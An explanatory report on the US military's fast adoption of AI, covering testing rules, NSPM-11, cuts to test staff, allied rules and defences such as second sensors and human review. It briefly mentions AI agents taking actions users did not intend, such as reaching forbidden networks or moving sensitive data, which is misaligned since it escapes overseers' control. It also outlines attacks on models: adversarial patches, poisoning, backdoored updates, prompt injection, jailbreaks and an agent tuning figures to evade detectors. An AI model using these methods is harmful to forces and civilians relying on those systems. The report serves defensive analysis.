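These arguments work best for hosted models that do office work, where an error does limited harm, and less well for a missile that will sit in storage for 20 years with the same vision model. The argument that armed forces learn by using a system is weak for both kinds of system when the danger is a deliberate attack, because an enemy may save the attack for a war.

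### The replies

Kane and Chaudhry object that the department can't evaluate what it adopts. They don't want it to slow down, and they think many of the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal". But even if a board waives the requirement to test a model, the department still needs people who know how to test one. The department also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the main projects in Hegseth's strategy, although removing barriers was meant to speed them up.

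They add that skipping evaluation may slow adoption in the end, because soldiers stop using a system they don't trust. It can also lead soldiers to trust a system too much. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members. Long testing had not prevented these errors. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature weapon with a narrow task and decades of testing behind it, unlike a language model fielded within a month.

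The Israeli military's use of Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, raises the same concern. According to a *+972 Magazine* investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the system flagged about 37,000 people, and officers estimated its error rate at 10 percent. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. The investigation also reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation.

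The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, when it correctly identified 60 percent of objects in an Army evaluation, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has changed since, and nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed. Intelligence officials nevertheless want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people, the number of staff needed in Army exercises, shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

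Kane and Chaudhry would let the department provisionally approve a model's effect on network security and then monitor it, because a model may be obsolete before a full review ends. They would still require a separate, independent evaluation to show that the model does what its vendor claims, and they write that a model whose accuracy has never been proved against human analysts "has no business in a targeting cell".

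In *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, raises the legal objection that Hegseth's memorandum lets officials negotiate away oversight that was mandatory for every project. Meanwhile, the staff who would judge each exception are leaving through retirements, buyouts and cuts. She calls the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee projects a risk to the integrity of government buying, and expects it to grow.

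Tillipman also told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor: Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy Will 'Pressure' Contractors to Move Fast*, that the memorandum does not mention any compensating controls for waived requirements. For example, a board that waived a full security test could insist that the system stay off the main network until the test was complete, but the memorandum does not require it to. The memorandum also does not tell the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't judge how it uses its power.

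Hegseth ordered contract language that allows the department to put a model to "any lawful use". Tillipman thinks officials will now have to justify adding terms on audits, data rights or testing. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the wider American habit of regulating AI through contracts "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

Few people on either side would defend an 18-month approval for a model that its developer replaces every few months. The two sides disagree about whether the department should build up its ability to test before or after it relaxes the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

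### Why each country might rush

Two countries can both rush new military AI systems into service even if both would be better off testing them properly. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to test or rush. The first number in each cell is A's score for that outcome and the second is B's. Higher scores are better.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

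Suppose two rival armed forces, A and B, each choose whether to test a machine learning system for security or rush it into use, and a higher score is better. If B tests, A scores 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A scores 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A should therefore rush whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both then score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how officials can adopt insecure systems even when they are careful and understand the risk.

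This result depends on the assumption that a rushed system works in battle. Suppose instead that the enemy can exploit it, so that it is worth little:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by testing, whether B tests (3 against 2) or rushes (2 against 1), so it has reason to test even without a treaty or any trust in B.

Officials don't know in advance which table applies. Let q be the chance that it is the second one, in which enemies can exploit rushed systems. A's average scores are then:

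if B tests: rushing = 4(1 − q) + 2q = 4 − 2q, and testing = 3

if B rushes: rushing = 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q, and testing = (1 − q) + 2q = 1 + q

In both cases, rushing is better if q is below one half, and testing is better if it is above. The exact threshold comes from the invented scores, but q would matter with other scores too. Two people who agree about the rivalry between the countries can still disagree about rushing because they differ on how easily an enemy could exploit the systems.

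Officials may well estimate q too low, because so few attacks on military models have become public. Suppose both countries believe q is 0.2 when it is really 0.7. Both then rush, and each averages 1.3, but a country that had tested while its rival rushed would have averaged 1.7.

The game also assumes that a tested system is secure, which may overstate the benefit of testing. If a year of testing leaves a vision model almost as easy to fool as before, rushing may be best after all.

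One of the two countries may also start ahead. Hegseth writes that the US military should "build on its lead". If that lead were a year and testing took three months, the US could test its systems and still field them first. A lead therefore weakens the argument for rushing, unless the rival is catching up quickly.

### Is China in the same race?

Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future", and American officials usually have China in mind as the rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University write that rival states are developing ideas of "intelligentized warfare", a Chinese military term for war in which AI plays a central part. They think such competition pressures US forces to adopt AI quickly and can make them less willing to evaluate it in depth.

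Purchases are better evidence of what an army is doing than its doctrine, which describes what it hopes to do. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military units had issued procurement notices seeking models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The state arms manufacturer Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. The notices and the vehicle show that China is trying to adopt the technology, but they don't show how many soldiers use it or whether it works under attack.

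Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese defence experts also worried about poor military data, inadequate testing, the trustworthiness of AI systems and the security of the networks that support them. Experts who want more funding have reason to stress such problems, and the review appeared before DeepSeek became widely known in 2025. Still, it is evidence against the view that China is rushing to adopt military AI without any concern for security.

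If Chinese commanders share these worries, they may hold systems back until they trust them, and the US would lose less by testing its own. If they ignore the worries and field weak systems, those systems are less of a threat and the US may be able to exploit them. China would pose the greatest danger to a country that paused for testing if Chinese forces fielded secure systems quickly. Public evidence neither confirms nor rules out that case.

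The race may also be partly self-fulfilling. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, said the Iran campaign showed other militaries how useful these systems can be. Chinese researchers were watching, and less than six weeks after the US department announced its eight vendors, a centre at Fudan University published *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of the limits on American military AI. Each side can point to the other's announcements as a reason to go faster, even though neither can see how much testing the other does.

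### Suppliers and budgets

The game treats each country as one decision-maker, but the people who decide have their own interests. In a memorandum, Hegseth told his AI office to measure how fast the main projects deploy their systems and report the results monthly. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memorandum sets no comparable measure for security.

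A programme manager who fields a model in March gets credit in that month's report. If an enemy exploits the model five years later, somebody else will probably have the job. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department doesn't measure success by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because the department's measure of "mission impact" ought to include performance. But a system can improve every mission until an enemy attacks it, so this measure won't reveal poor security in time.

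Suppliers also benefit from fast adoption. In 2025 the department awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their general-purpose models, and the Army announced plans to buy up to $10 billion of software from Palantir. That year's draft defence bill would have weakened some testing requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. The Brennan Center warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees products they profit from.

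Palantir's Shyam Sankar praised Hegseth's strategy in an article for the Hudson Institute, particularly the decision to give each main project a single leader with full control. He may well be right that clear responsibility produces better systems, but his company sells Maven Smart System, so his support is weak evidence that faster buying is good for security. Suppliers' commercial interest in the policy also doesn't prove that they caused it, since the department had military reasons for wanting it.

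A system that succeeds gets more money and more users. In March 2026 the department decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. By September, according to Croxton, staff were also using it for logistics, supply-chain and budgeting data. Each new use makes the system more valuable and harder to switch off. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that as such tools become normal across a defence ministry, staff may give up human consideration to gain speed.

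Stanley has a different worry about the pace, which is that the department may run out of computing power. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he told the conference Harper covered. A shortage would threaten availability even without an attack. It could also leave less computing power for red teams, whose automated attacks on a model can take thousands of attempts.

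### The example of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the most persuasive example for those who want armed forces to adopt AI quickly. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt, 2024), Mark Milley, formerly the top US military officer, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, used it to argue that the US was unprepared. They describe skies full of drones that use AI to avoid obstacles and identify possible targets. In such a war, a drone that can finish its flight after the enemy jams its radio is useful immediately, even if a well-disguised target would fool it.

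An army under attack can reasonably accept the risk of using machine learning before it is secure, because the makers of cheap strike drones can fix flaws in the next batch. They also learn about flaws quickly, because the enemy tries to defeat the drones every day and has little reason to save a technique for a later war.

Few of these conditions hold for a country at peace that is buying equipment to last for decades. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". That may be sensible for cheap drones and office software, but for a vision model in a missile that will spend years in storage, it means accepting wartime risk without the daily combat from which Ukrainian engineers learn what to fix.

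## What security checks does military AI pass before and after it is fielded?

A US missile with a vision model must pass several official checks before it goes into storage, but the Department of Defense designed most of them for ordinary software. In July 2025 the department published a guide to adapting these checks for AI. The department presents the guide mainly as advice, so each military organisation can adjust it, and the people responsible for a system choose the measures they consider appropriate and feasible.

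| Stage | What officials check in ordinary software | What they add for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The harm if secrets leak, outputs are wrong or the system stops | The sensitivity of the training data and the outputs |
| Contract | The supplier's security and the components in the program | Where the model and its data came from |
| Test and evaluation | Known flaws, the code, and resistance to break-ins | Performance on test data, tampering with the model, and attacks on it |
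| Authorization to operate | The remaining risk of the whole system | Evidence about the model, which goes into the system's file |
| Monitoring | Intrusions and newly discovered flaws | Unusual outputs and suspicious inputs |
| Updates | Whether a patch works and is safe | Whether a new or retrained model changes the system's risk |

### Requirements and contract

Officials first rate how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The ratings determine which controls the system needs, such as encryption or stricter logins. If the system contains a model, officials should also consider what the model's outputs could reveal, and review the ratings at least every time the system comes up for reauthorization. The guide also tells data teams to plan for the risk that a model will piece together secrets from unclassified documents.

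The contract largely determines what DoD can find out about a product. A supplier of ordinary software can provide a software bill of materials, which lists the program's components so that a security team can check each one for known flaws. For a model, this list names the code libraries but doesn't show what the model learned or whether somebody tampered with its data. DoD therefore also wants records of where the data came from and how reliable it is.

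Suppliers don't always provide records about their AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO surveyed ten military organisations about one AI system each, and the Air Force complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. As with security requirements for weapons, a buyer who leaves these records out of the contract will probably have to pay extra for them.

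### Testing

Engineers scan the software for flaws listed in public catalogues, review the code and fix any serious problems. They then test the model again, because changes to the surrounding software could affect the model's performance. If they can't fix a serious flaw, the authorizing official can refuse approval or let the system run with the risk on record and a plan for dealing with it.

A clean scan is weak evidence that the model itself is secure. A catalogue may list an error in the program that loads the model, but not a printed sheet that makes the model label a tank as a truck. The guide names evasion, poisoning and attacks that extract training data among the threats, and it calls for tests in conditions that resemble contested operations, but it sets no minimum score. DoD writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is enough. That is reasonable, since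 an office chatbot and a target detector need different tests, but two officials could therefore approve models that differ greatly in how easily an enemy can fool them.

DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, has tried to give testers better tools. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in 2019, produced free software called Armory, which runs repeatable attacks against a model and its defences. Its researchers also released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs, taken in real places, of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. In 2024 DARPA handed GARD's tools to the department's AI office. The tools make a model's weaknesses easier to measure, but the programme did not produce a way to guarantee that a model will resist deception.

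DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), began in 2025 and concentrates on complete systems. It aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises, using methods such as poisoning, printed patterns and model theft. These exercises are much closer to what an enemy would do than tests on stored pictures. The public may learn little from them, because detailed results for a vehicle would help an enemy attack it.

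### Authorization covers the system, not the model

A model doesn't need its own authorization to operate. A team assesses the model and adds the results to the file for the servers, vehicle or device that runs it. The authorizing official then decides whether the risk of the whole system is acceptable.

Judging the whole system makes sense, because a second sensor or a human check can make up for a weak model. But the arrangement leaves it unclear who is responsible for a model that an enemy can fool. DoD writes that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although it says performance figures should inform their decisions. A detector that misses a tank under a printed sheet has both a performance problem and a security problem. The security official might leave the problem to the testers, who would miss it if they used only ordinary pictures.

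One organisation can also reuse another's evidence instead of repeating every test, provided it checks that the evidence fits the new use. This saves a lot of time when ten units want the same chatbot. Reuse is riskier when a unit wants to use a vehicle detector over forest that was tested over desert, because its ordinary errors and the disguises that best fool it may both be different there.

### Slow approvals that didn't make systems safe

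In September 2025, Department officials announced that the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct would replace the approval framework on which the July guide is based. They said the old framework relied too much on fixed checklists and manual work, which delayed new systems and still left them vulnerable. The weapon tests of 2012 to 2017 support this view, because testers often broke into systems that had the listed protections installed.

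The new process is supposed to rely more on automation and continuous monitoring. The department was already developing a continuous authorization, which a system keeps as long as it meets conditions that include active defence against attacks. In July 2025 officials were still working out what those conditions should be for AI. A checklist item on whether anyone has tested a model against disguises is a poor substitute for the test, but abolishing the checklist won't get the test done either. The officials' complaint is therefore a good argument for replacing paperwork with red-team attacks, but a weak one for approving systems with less evidence.

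### After approval

Once a system is running, its operators should watch for outputs that depart from the model's trained behaviour, large volumes of misleading data, and queries designed to make monitoring use more resources. They must review the security controls at least once a year. An authorizing official can accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but must justify this in writing. Under the guide, the AI office and system owners decide how often to check performance and how far it may fall before somebody has to act.

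Monitoring works better for hosted models than for edge models. The operator of a central server can record every query and answer, but a drone without a radio link sends nothing back, and the vision model in a stored missile produces no outputs to monitor. Nearly all the evidence about these weapons therefore has to come from tests before use and occasional trials of a sample.

Adding a model to an approved system usually does not require a new authorization, though a team must assess the model first and the authorizing official can require one anyway. This lighter review gets better models to troops sooner, but the model may be the part of the system that changes most often, and a new model can be much easier to fool than the old one even if its connections and permissions are the same.

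The guide also doesn't apply retroactively, much as the British rules for connected devices affect only new products. Owners of systems already in operation should use the guide in their annual reviews and, if feasible, when they upgrade the systems, so fielded systems will come under the new advice gradually.

### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. It replaces one that President Biden signed in October 2024, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains.

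The policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Security falls mainly under assurance, which requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. The memorandum calls for security as well as speed, but leaves officials to settle conflicts between the two.

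It defines AI security as the use of appropriate protection to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, "from design through deployment". This covers everything from chips and data centres to the systems used to label training data, so a poisoned set of labels counts as a security problem even if nobody breaks into the finished system. The definition of robustness is also demanding, as it requires a system to keep up its performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Vision models can't yet meet that standard, so officials will have to decide how large a shortfall to accept.

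NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" to cover both technical malfunctions and attacks, but the public text never uses the term again or makes any agency responsible for incident response. The memorandum called for a classified annex, which may assign that responsibility.

The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to write a joint strategy that set baseline AI security practices for all the agencies. By the same deadline, they had to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, including ways to maintain high-security systems in service. If the methods are good, they could supply the common standard that the 2025 guide lacks.

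It isn't publicly clear whether the agencies met this deadline, which was for submitting the two documents. White House officials review both before publication, and some of the test methods may stay classified. Another policy, on governing AI in national security systems, was due by 3 September. The Committee on National Security Systems was one of the bodies responsible for it. President Trump re-established the committee in a separate memorandum in June, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

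The NSA and other agencies did publish guidance on 20 October, but on a narrower subject. NSA (2026) sets out ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating models, and refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", as US documents issued since 29 September may do. It covers agents that take significant actions their users didn't intend, such as contacting a forbidden network, moving sensitive data or breaking into another system. Red teams need this advice because an agent under test can do real damage if its test environment isn't properly isolated. The guidance doesn't replace baseline practices that would also cover a targeting model or a drone. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners had published advice that applies more directly to poisoning, such as signing datasets digitally and recording where data came from.

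### When a vendor has to ask before fixing a model

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

This protects against three dangers. A supplier's well-meant update to a hosted model could change how it ranks targets without any commander knowing. An enemy who broke into the supplier's update system could install a backdoor through an update. A supplier could also withdraw its model in a dispute, which was a particular concern after the department's quarrel with Anthropic.

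The same rule could delay a repair. Suppose a supplier discovers a new prompt injection attack on Friday and has a corrected model ready for all its customers on Saturday. Its commercial customers get the correction at once, while the military's copy stays vulnerable until an official approves the change. If an enemy had a 1 percent chance of exploiting the flaw on each day of waiting, the chance of at least one successful attack would be:

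2-day approval: 1 − 0.99² = 2 percent

14-day approval: 1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13 percent

The daily risk figure is invented. The risk would probably rise once other customers had the fix, because an attacker could compare the old and new versions to see what had changed.

The public text doesn't define "materially". A new filter that blocks one malicious phrase might not count, while a retrained model almost certainly would. A cautious supplier will ask about both, because NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, but these let them keep working with a company and don't provide a quick way to approve a repair.

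A rule against disabling a system creates a similar problem. If a supplier finds a backdoor in its own model, switching the model off may be safest, but in the middle of an operation that could be worse than leaving it on. The government has good reason to want to make that decision itself, but it then needs someone who can make it at any hour.

Contracts could resolve much of the tension between fixing security flaws quickly and testing changes first. They could define a class of urgent security changes that a supplier may make immediately and report within hours, as long as officials can restore the previous version. Larger changes would have to be tested first. The two sides would need to agree on examples of each category in advance, because vague categories would lead to disputes over which changes qualify as urgent.

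A contract clause can make it a breach for a supplier to change a model on the supplier's own servers, but it can't remove the technical ability to do so. To remove that ability, the government has to run its own copy on hardware the supplier can't reach, which makes government staff responsible for installing every correction.

### What Congress ordered

Congress had asked for a security policy six months before NSPM-11. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put one into effect for AI across the department. The policy must cover testing, monitoring and staff training, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) names seven threats that it has to address:

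- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when somebody loads it
- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules
- attacks through suppliers

The list of seven threats suits language models better than weapons, because it doesn't mention evasion. Congress introduced the list with the word "including", so the department can add other threats, and the law also calls for standards that protect systems against manipulation. But an official could write a policy that covered all seven threats and did not address evasion, such as a tank painted to avoid recognition.

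The act also ordered a review of how well the department secures its AI, with a report due to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The review must identify security gaps and assess the risk from software that staff use without permission, including models from hostile countries. The section doesn't require the department to publish the report, which would answer many of the questions outsiders have about these systems.

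### Fewer people to test weapons

Testing depends on staff as well as rules. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said that the office had redundant functions that no law required and that the changes would save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30.

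The office has since regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers by area, although its figures for May 2025 cover only 89 of the 126 posts.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land and space warfare areas | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
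| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber programme is nearly back to its former size, so the department has not abandoned independent security testing. But the warfare areas have less than half their former posts. Before the cuts, the office's oversight list had about four programmes for each of those posts. With the shorter list of 173 programmes, there were about ten per post in June 2025 and six in January 2026. These ratios are rough because they leave out military staff and include unfilled posts.

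The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in areas they didn't know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff have an interest in arguing for more colleagues, but GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. Staff lost access to centralised test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. They also have fewer secure rooms, which makes it harder to oversee classified weapons.

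Many newer programmes never reach the office. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps, according to Military Times. Some of the office's staff worry that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests. Fast-track programmes still have testers, but they work for the service that wants the weapon.

Members of Congress objected to the cuts in an August letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They pointed out that the fiscal 2026 act requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by 31 July. Those reports gave outsiders one of the few regular accounts of how weapons perform in trials, so their removal makes it harder to judge whether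 the smaller office is missing problems.

The department's testing rules already had shortcomings. In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The department fully agreed with seven and partly with five. By August it had not addressed any of the 13, according to the letter. Repeated testing is particularly useful for models because their suppliers replace them so often.

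### Three of ten posts filled

The Responsible AI Division in the department's AI office is meant to build trust in AI by assessing, testing and monitoring it. "Responsible AI" is broader than security and includes lawful and ethical use, but much of the work overlaps. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing GAO's October review, reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Officials doubted it would fill the rest while the AI office was being reorganized.

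The department's main forum for this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. Four military organisations said collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that period. The council has started meeting again but has no charter to define its duties or how often it meets. In April 2026, four years after the department published its responsible AI plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished.

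EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* describes a GAO survey of ten AI systems. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, while three didn't know whether it would happen. Four had not identified the operational risks. The Marine Corps responded that the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive models run.

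Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department, and the respondents answered in mid-2025, before its largest expansion of AI use. Some systems may also have been at an early stage. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a model can't rely on monitoring to catch an attack.

The AI office leads the adoption of AI and also oversees its responsible use, and these two jobs can conflict. GAO notes that the office used to report to the deputy defence secretary but has been under the department's research chief since August 2025. The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing needs. The staffing work may be delayed because the department still hadn't acted on GAO's earlier advice to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department can't easily plan how many AI testers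 to hire if it doesn't know how many it has.

### British and NATO rules

Britain puts more of its rules for military AI in one place than the United States does. In November 2024 its defence ministry issued JSP 936, a ministry-wide directive on dependable AI that treats security together with safety, law and ethics throughout a system's life. Each main defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, which makes it easier to know whom to ask about a model that is both inaccurate and easy to fool. American guidance divides that question between testers and authorizing officials. The British directive's effectiveness still depends on the evidence those officers receive.

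NATO's rules are more general, because the alliance mostly depends on its members' forces and their national approval procedures. Its principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for tests of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, within well-defined uses. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test facilities that members could share. The NATO principles, the British directive and the American guide all lack a minimum score for resistance to attack.

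NATO faces the same pressure to move quickly. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven Smart System for its military headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. Using the same supplier could let allies share test results and warnings. But NSPM-11 gives only the US government the power to approve changes, so American and allied commanders might receive the correction for a flaw in a shared model at different times.

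## What protection can be added to a system already in use?

Engineers can't make a fielded model safe against every attack, so most of the protection its owner can add goes into the system around it. Lohn advises defenders to assume that attackers will succeed against some part of a machine learning system and to design the rest to limit the damage. The owner can add a second source of information, have people check the output, restrict what the software may do, and prepare to detect and respond to attacks. Some of these measures take an afternoon, but others are possible only if someone planned for them during the system's design.

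### A second sensor

Suppose a drone's camera misses 10 percent of tanks and its radar also misses 10 percent. If the two failures are unrelated, both sensors miss 1 percent of tanks (10% × 10%). But if a disguise that defeats the camera also defeats the radar half the time, both miss 5 percent (10% × 50%). Adding the radar then halves the number of missed tanks instead of cutting it to a tenth.

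The drone also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10 percent of tanks and wrongly reports a tank in 2 percent of empty scenes, and their failures are unrelated. If the drone reports a tank whenever either sensor finds one, it misses 1 percent of tanks but raises a false alarm in about 4 percent of empty scenes. If both sensors have to agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the drone misses 19 percent of tanks. The first rule works better against hidden tanks and the second against decoys, and an enemy can use both. Sending disagreements to an analyst avoids the choice but takes up the analyst's time.

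Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, tested an attack on two detectors at once. One detector used a camera, and the other combined the camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. They took recordings made by cars on public roads and inserted a computer-generated pedestrian 5 to 15 metres in front of the car. An AI agent then changed the pedestrian's shape and clothing about 100 times, keeping the changes that made the detectors less likely to report a person.

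| Pedestrian figure | Missed by camera detector | Missed by camera-and-lidar detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Tuned against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Tuned against the camera-and-lidar detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Tuned against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Both detectors missed an ordinary figure 1 percent of the time, which is the rate expected if their failures were unrelated (5% × 20%). The result for the figure tuned against both was also close to the rate expected from unrelated failures (68% × 96% = 65%). The attacker needed only a figure that each detector was likely to miss, even if the detectors had no blind spot in common. So an army that tests a second sensor on ordinary vehicles, and finds its mistakes unrelated to the camera's, learns little about how the two would perform against an enemy who has studied both. The second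 detector helped a great deal against an attacker who had studied only the camera detector, because it still found most of the figures that the camera detector missed.

Nobody built these figures, and the attacker could see both detectors' confidence scores. Both detectors also relied on the camera, so they were not fully separate. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-and-lidar detector the researchers tried, and a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. *CDUPatch* (2025) presents a pattern designed to fool visible-light and infrared detectors together, which matters for drones because a thermal camera is an obvious addition to them. The pattern exploits the way a material's colour affects how warm it looks.

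Fitting a new sensor to a finished drone takes space, power and a data connection, any of which the drone may lack. It is easier to compare the detector's output with information the army already has, such as another drone's view of the same road or a radio intercept from the area, because this needs only new software at the ground station. Running a second vision model on the same camera images is easier still, but the two models are more likely to make the same mistakes.

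### A person who checks the output

People are much better at catching a machine's errors when they have something to check its output against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), civilians played a simplified drone-strike game. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one of them was marked. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent in an online one with 423. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72 percent to 54 percent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 percent online, when the robot disagreed.

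Future army officers did much better at a different task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them a recommendation. In the easier cases where an AI contradicted their first answer, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians of similar age and education. Counting only the cases in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

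The cadets' training may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but it can't explain why the civilians in the second study also resisted bad advice fairly well. A likelier reason is that people in the aircraft task could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds. Neither experiment involved real targets, but if this explanation is right, an analyst who can open the original drone footage is a much better safeguard than a commander who sees a yellow box on a map.

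The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44 percent of cases, about as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified it as civilian. Warning staff that a model is unreliable may therefore make them ignore it when it is right. However, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way.

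Time pressure tends to make people rely more on the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or a poorer view. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) varied only the time. Its 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and then saw the answer of a system that was right 92 percent of the time. They changed their decisions in 17.7 percent of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8 percent after a 10-second view.

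It is less certain that hurried people accept more of the machine's errors. When the face-matching system was wrong, participants lost 44 percent of their initial accuracy in the 2-second trials and 31 percent in the 10-second ones, but the system made only two errors at each speed, and the difference could have been due to chance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, calls the wider evidence on time pressure mixed. The concern is still plausible because a reviewer with 72 seconds for each target has little time to become sure of an answer. Participants who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who had been sure.

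Human review can also reduce accuracy in ordinary use. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study were right 79 percent of the time with the system's help, compared with 65 percent on their own and 92 percent for the system alone. They corrected some of the system's errors but overruled a larger number of its correct answers. Armies may therefore get more from carefully reviewing the most important decisions than from quickly checking every one.

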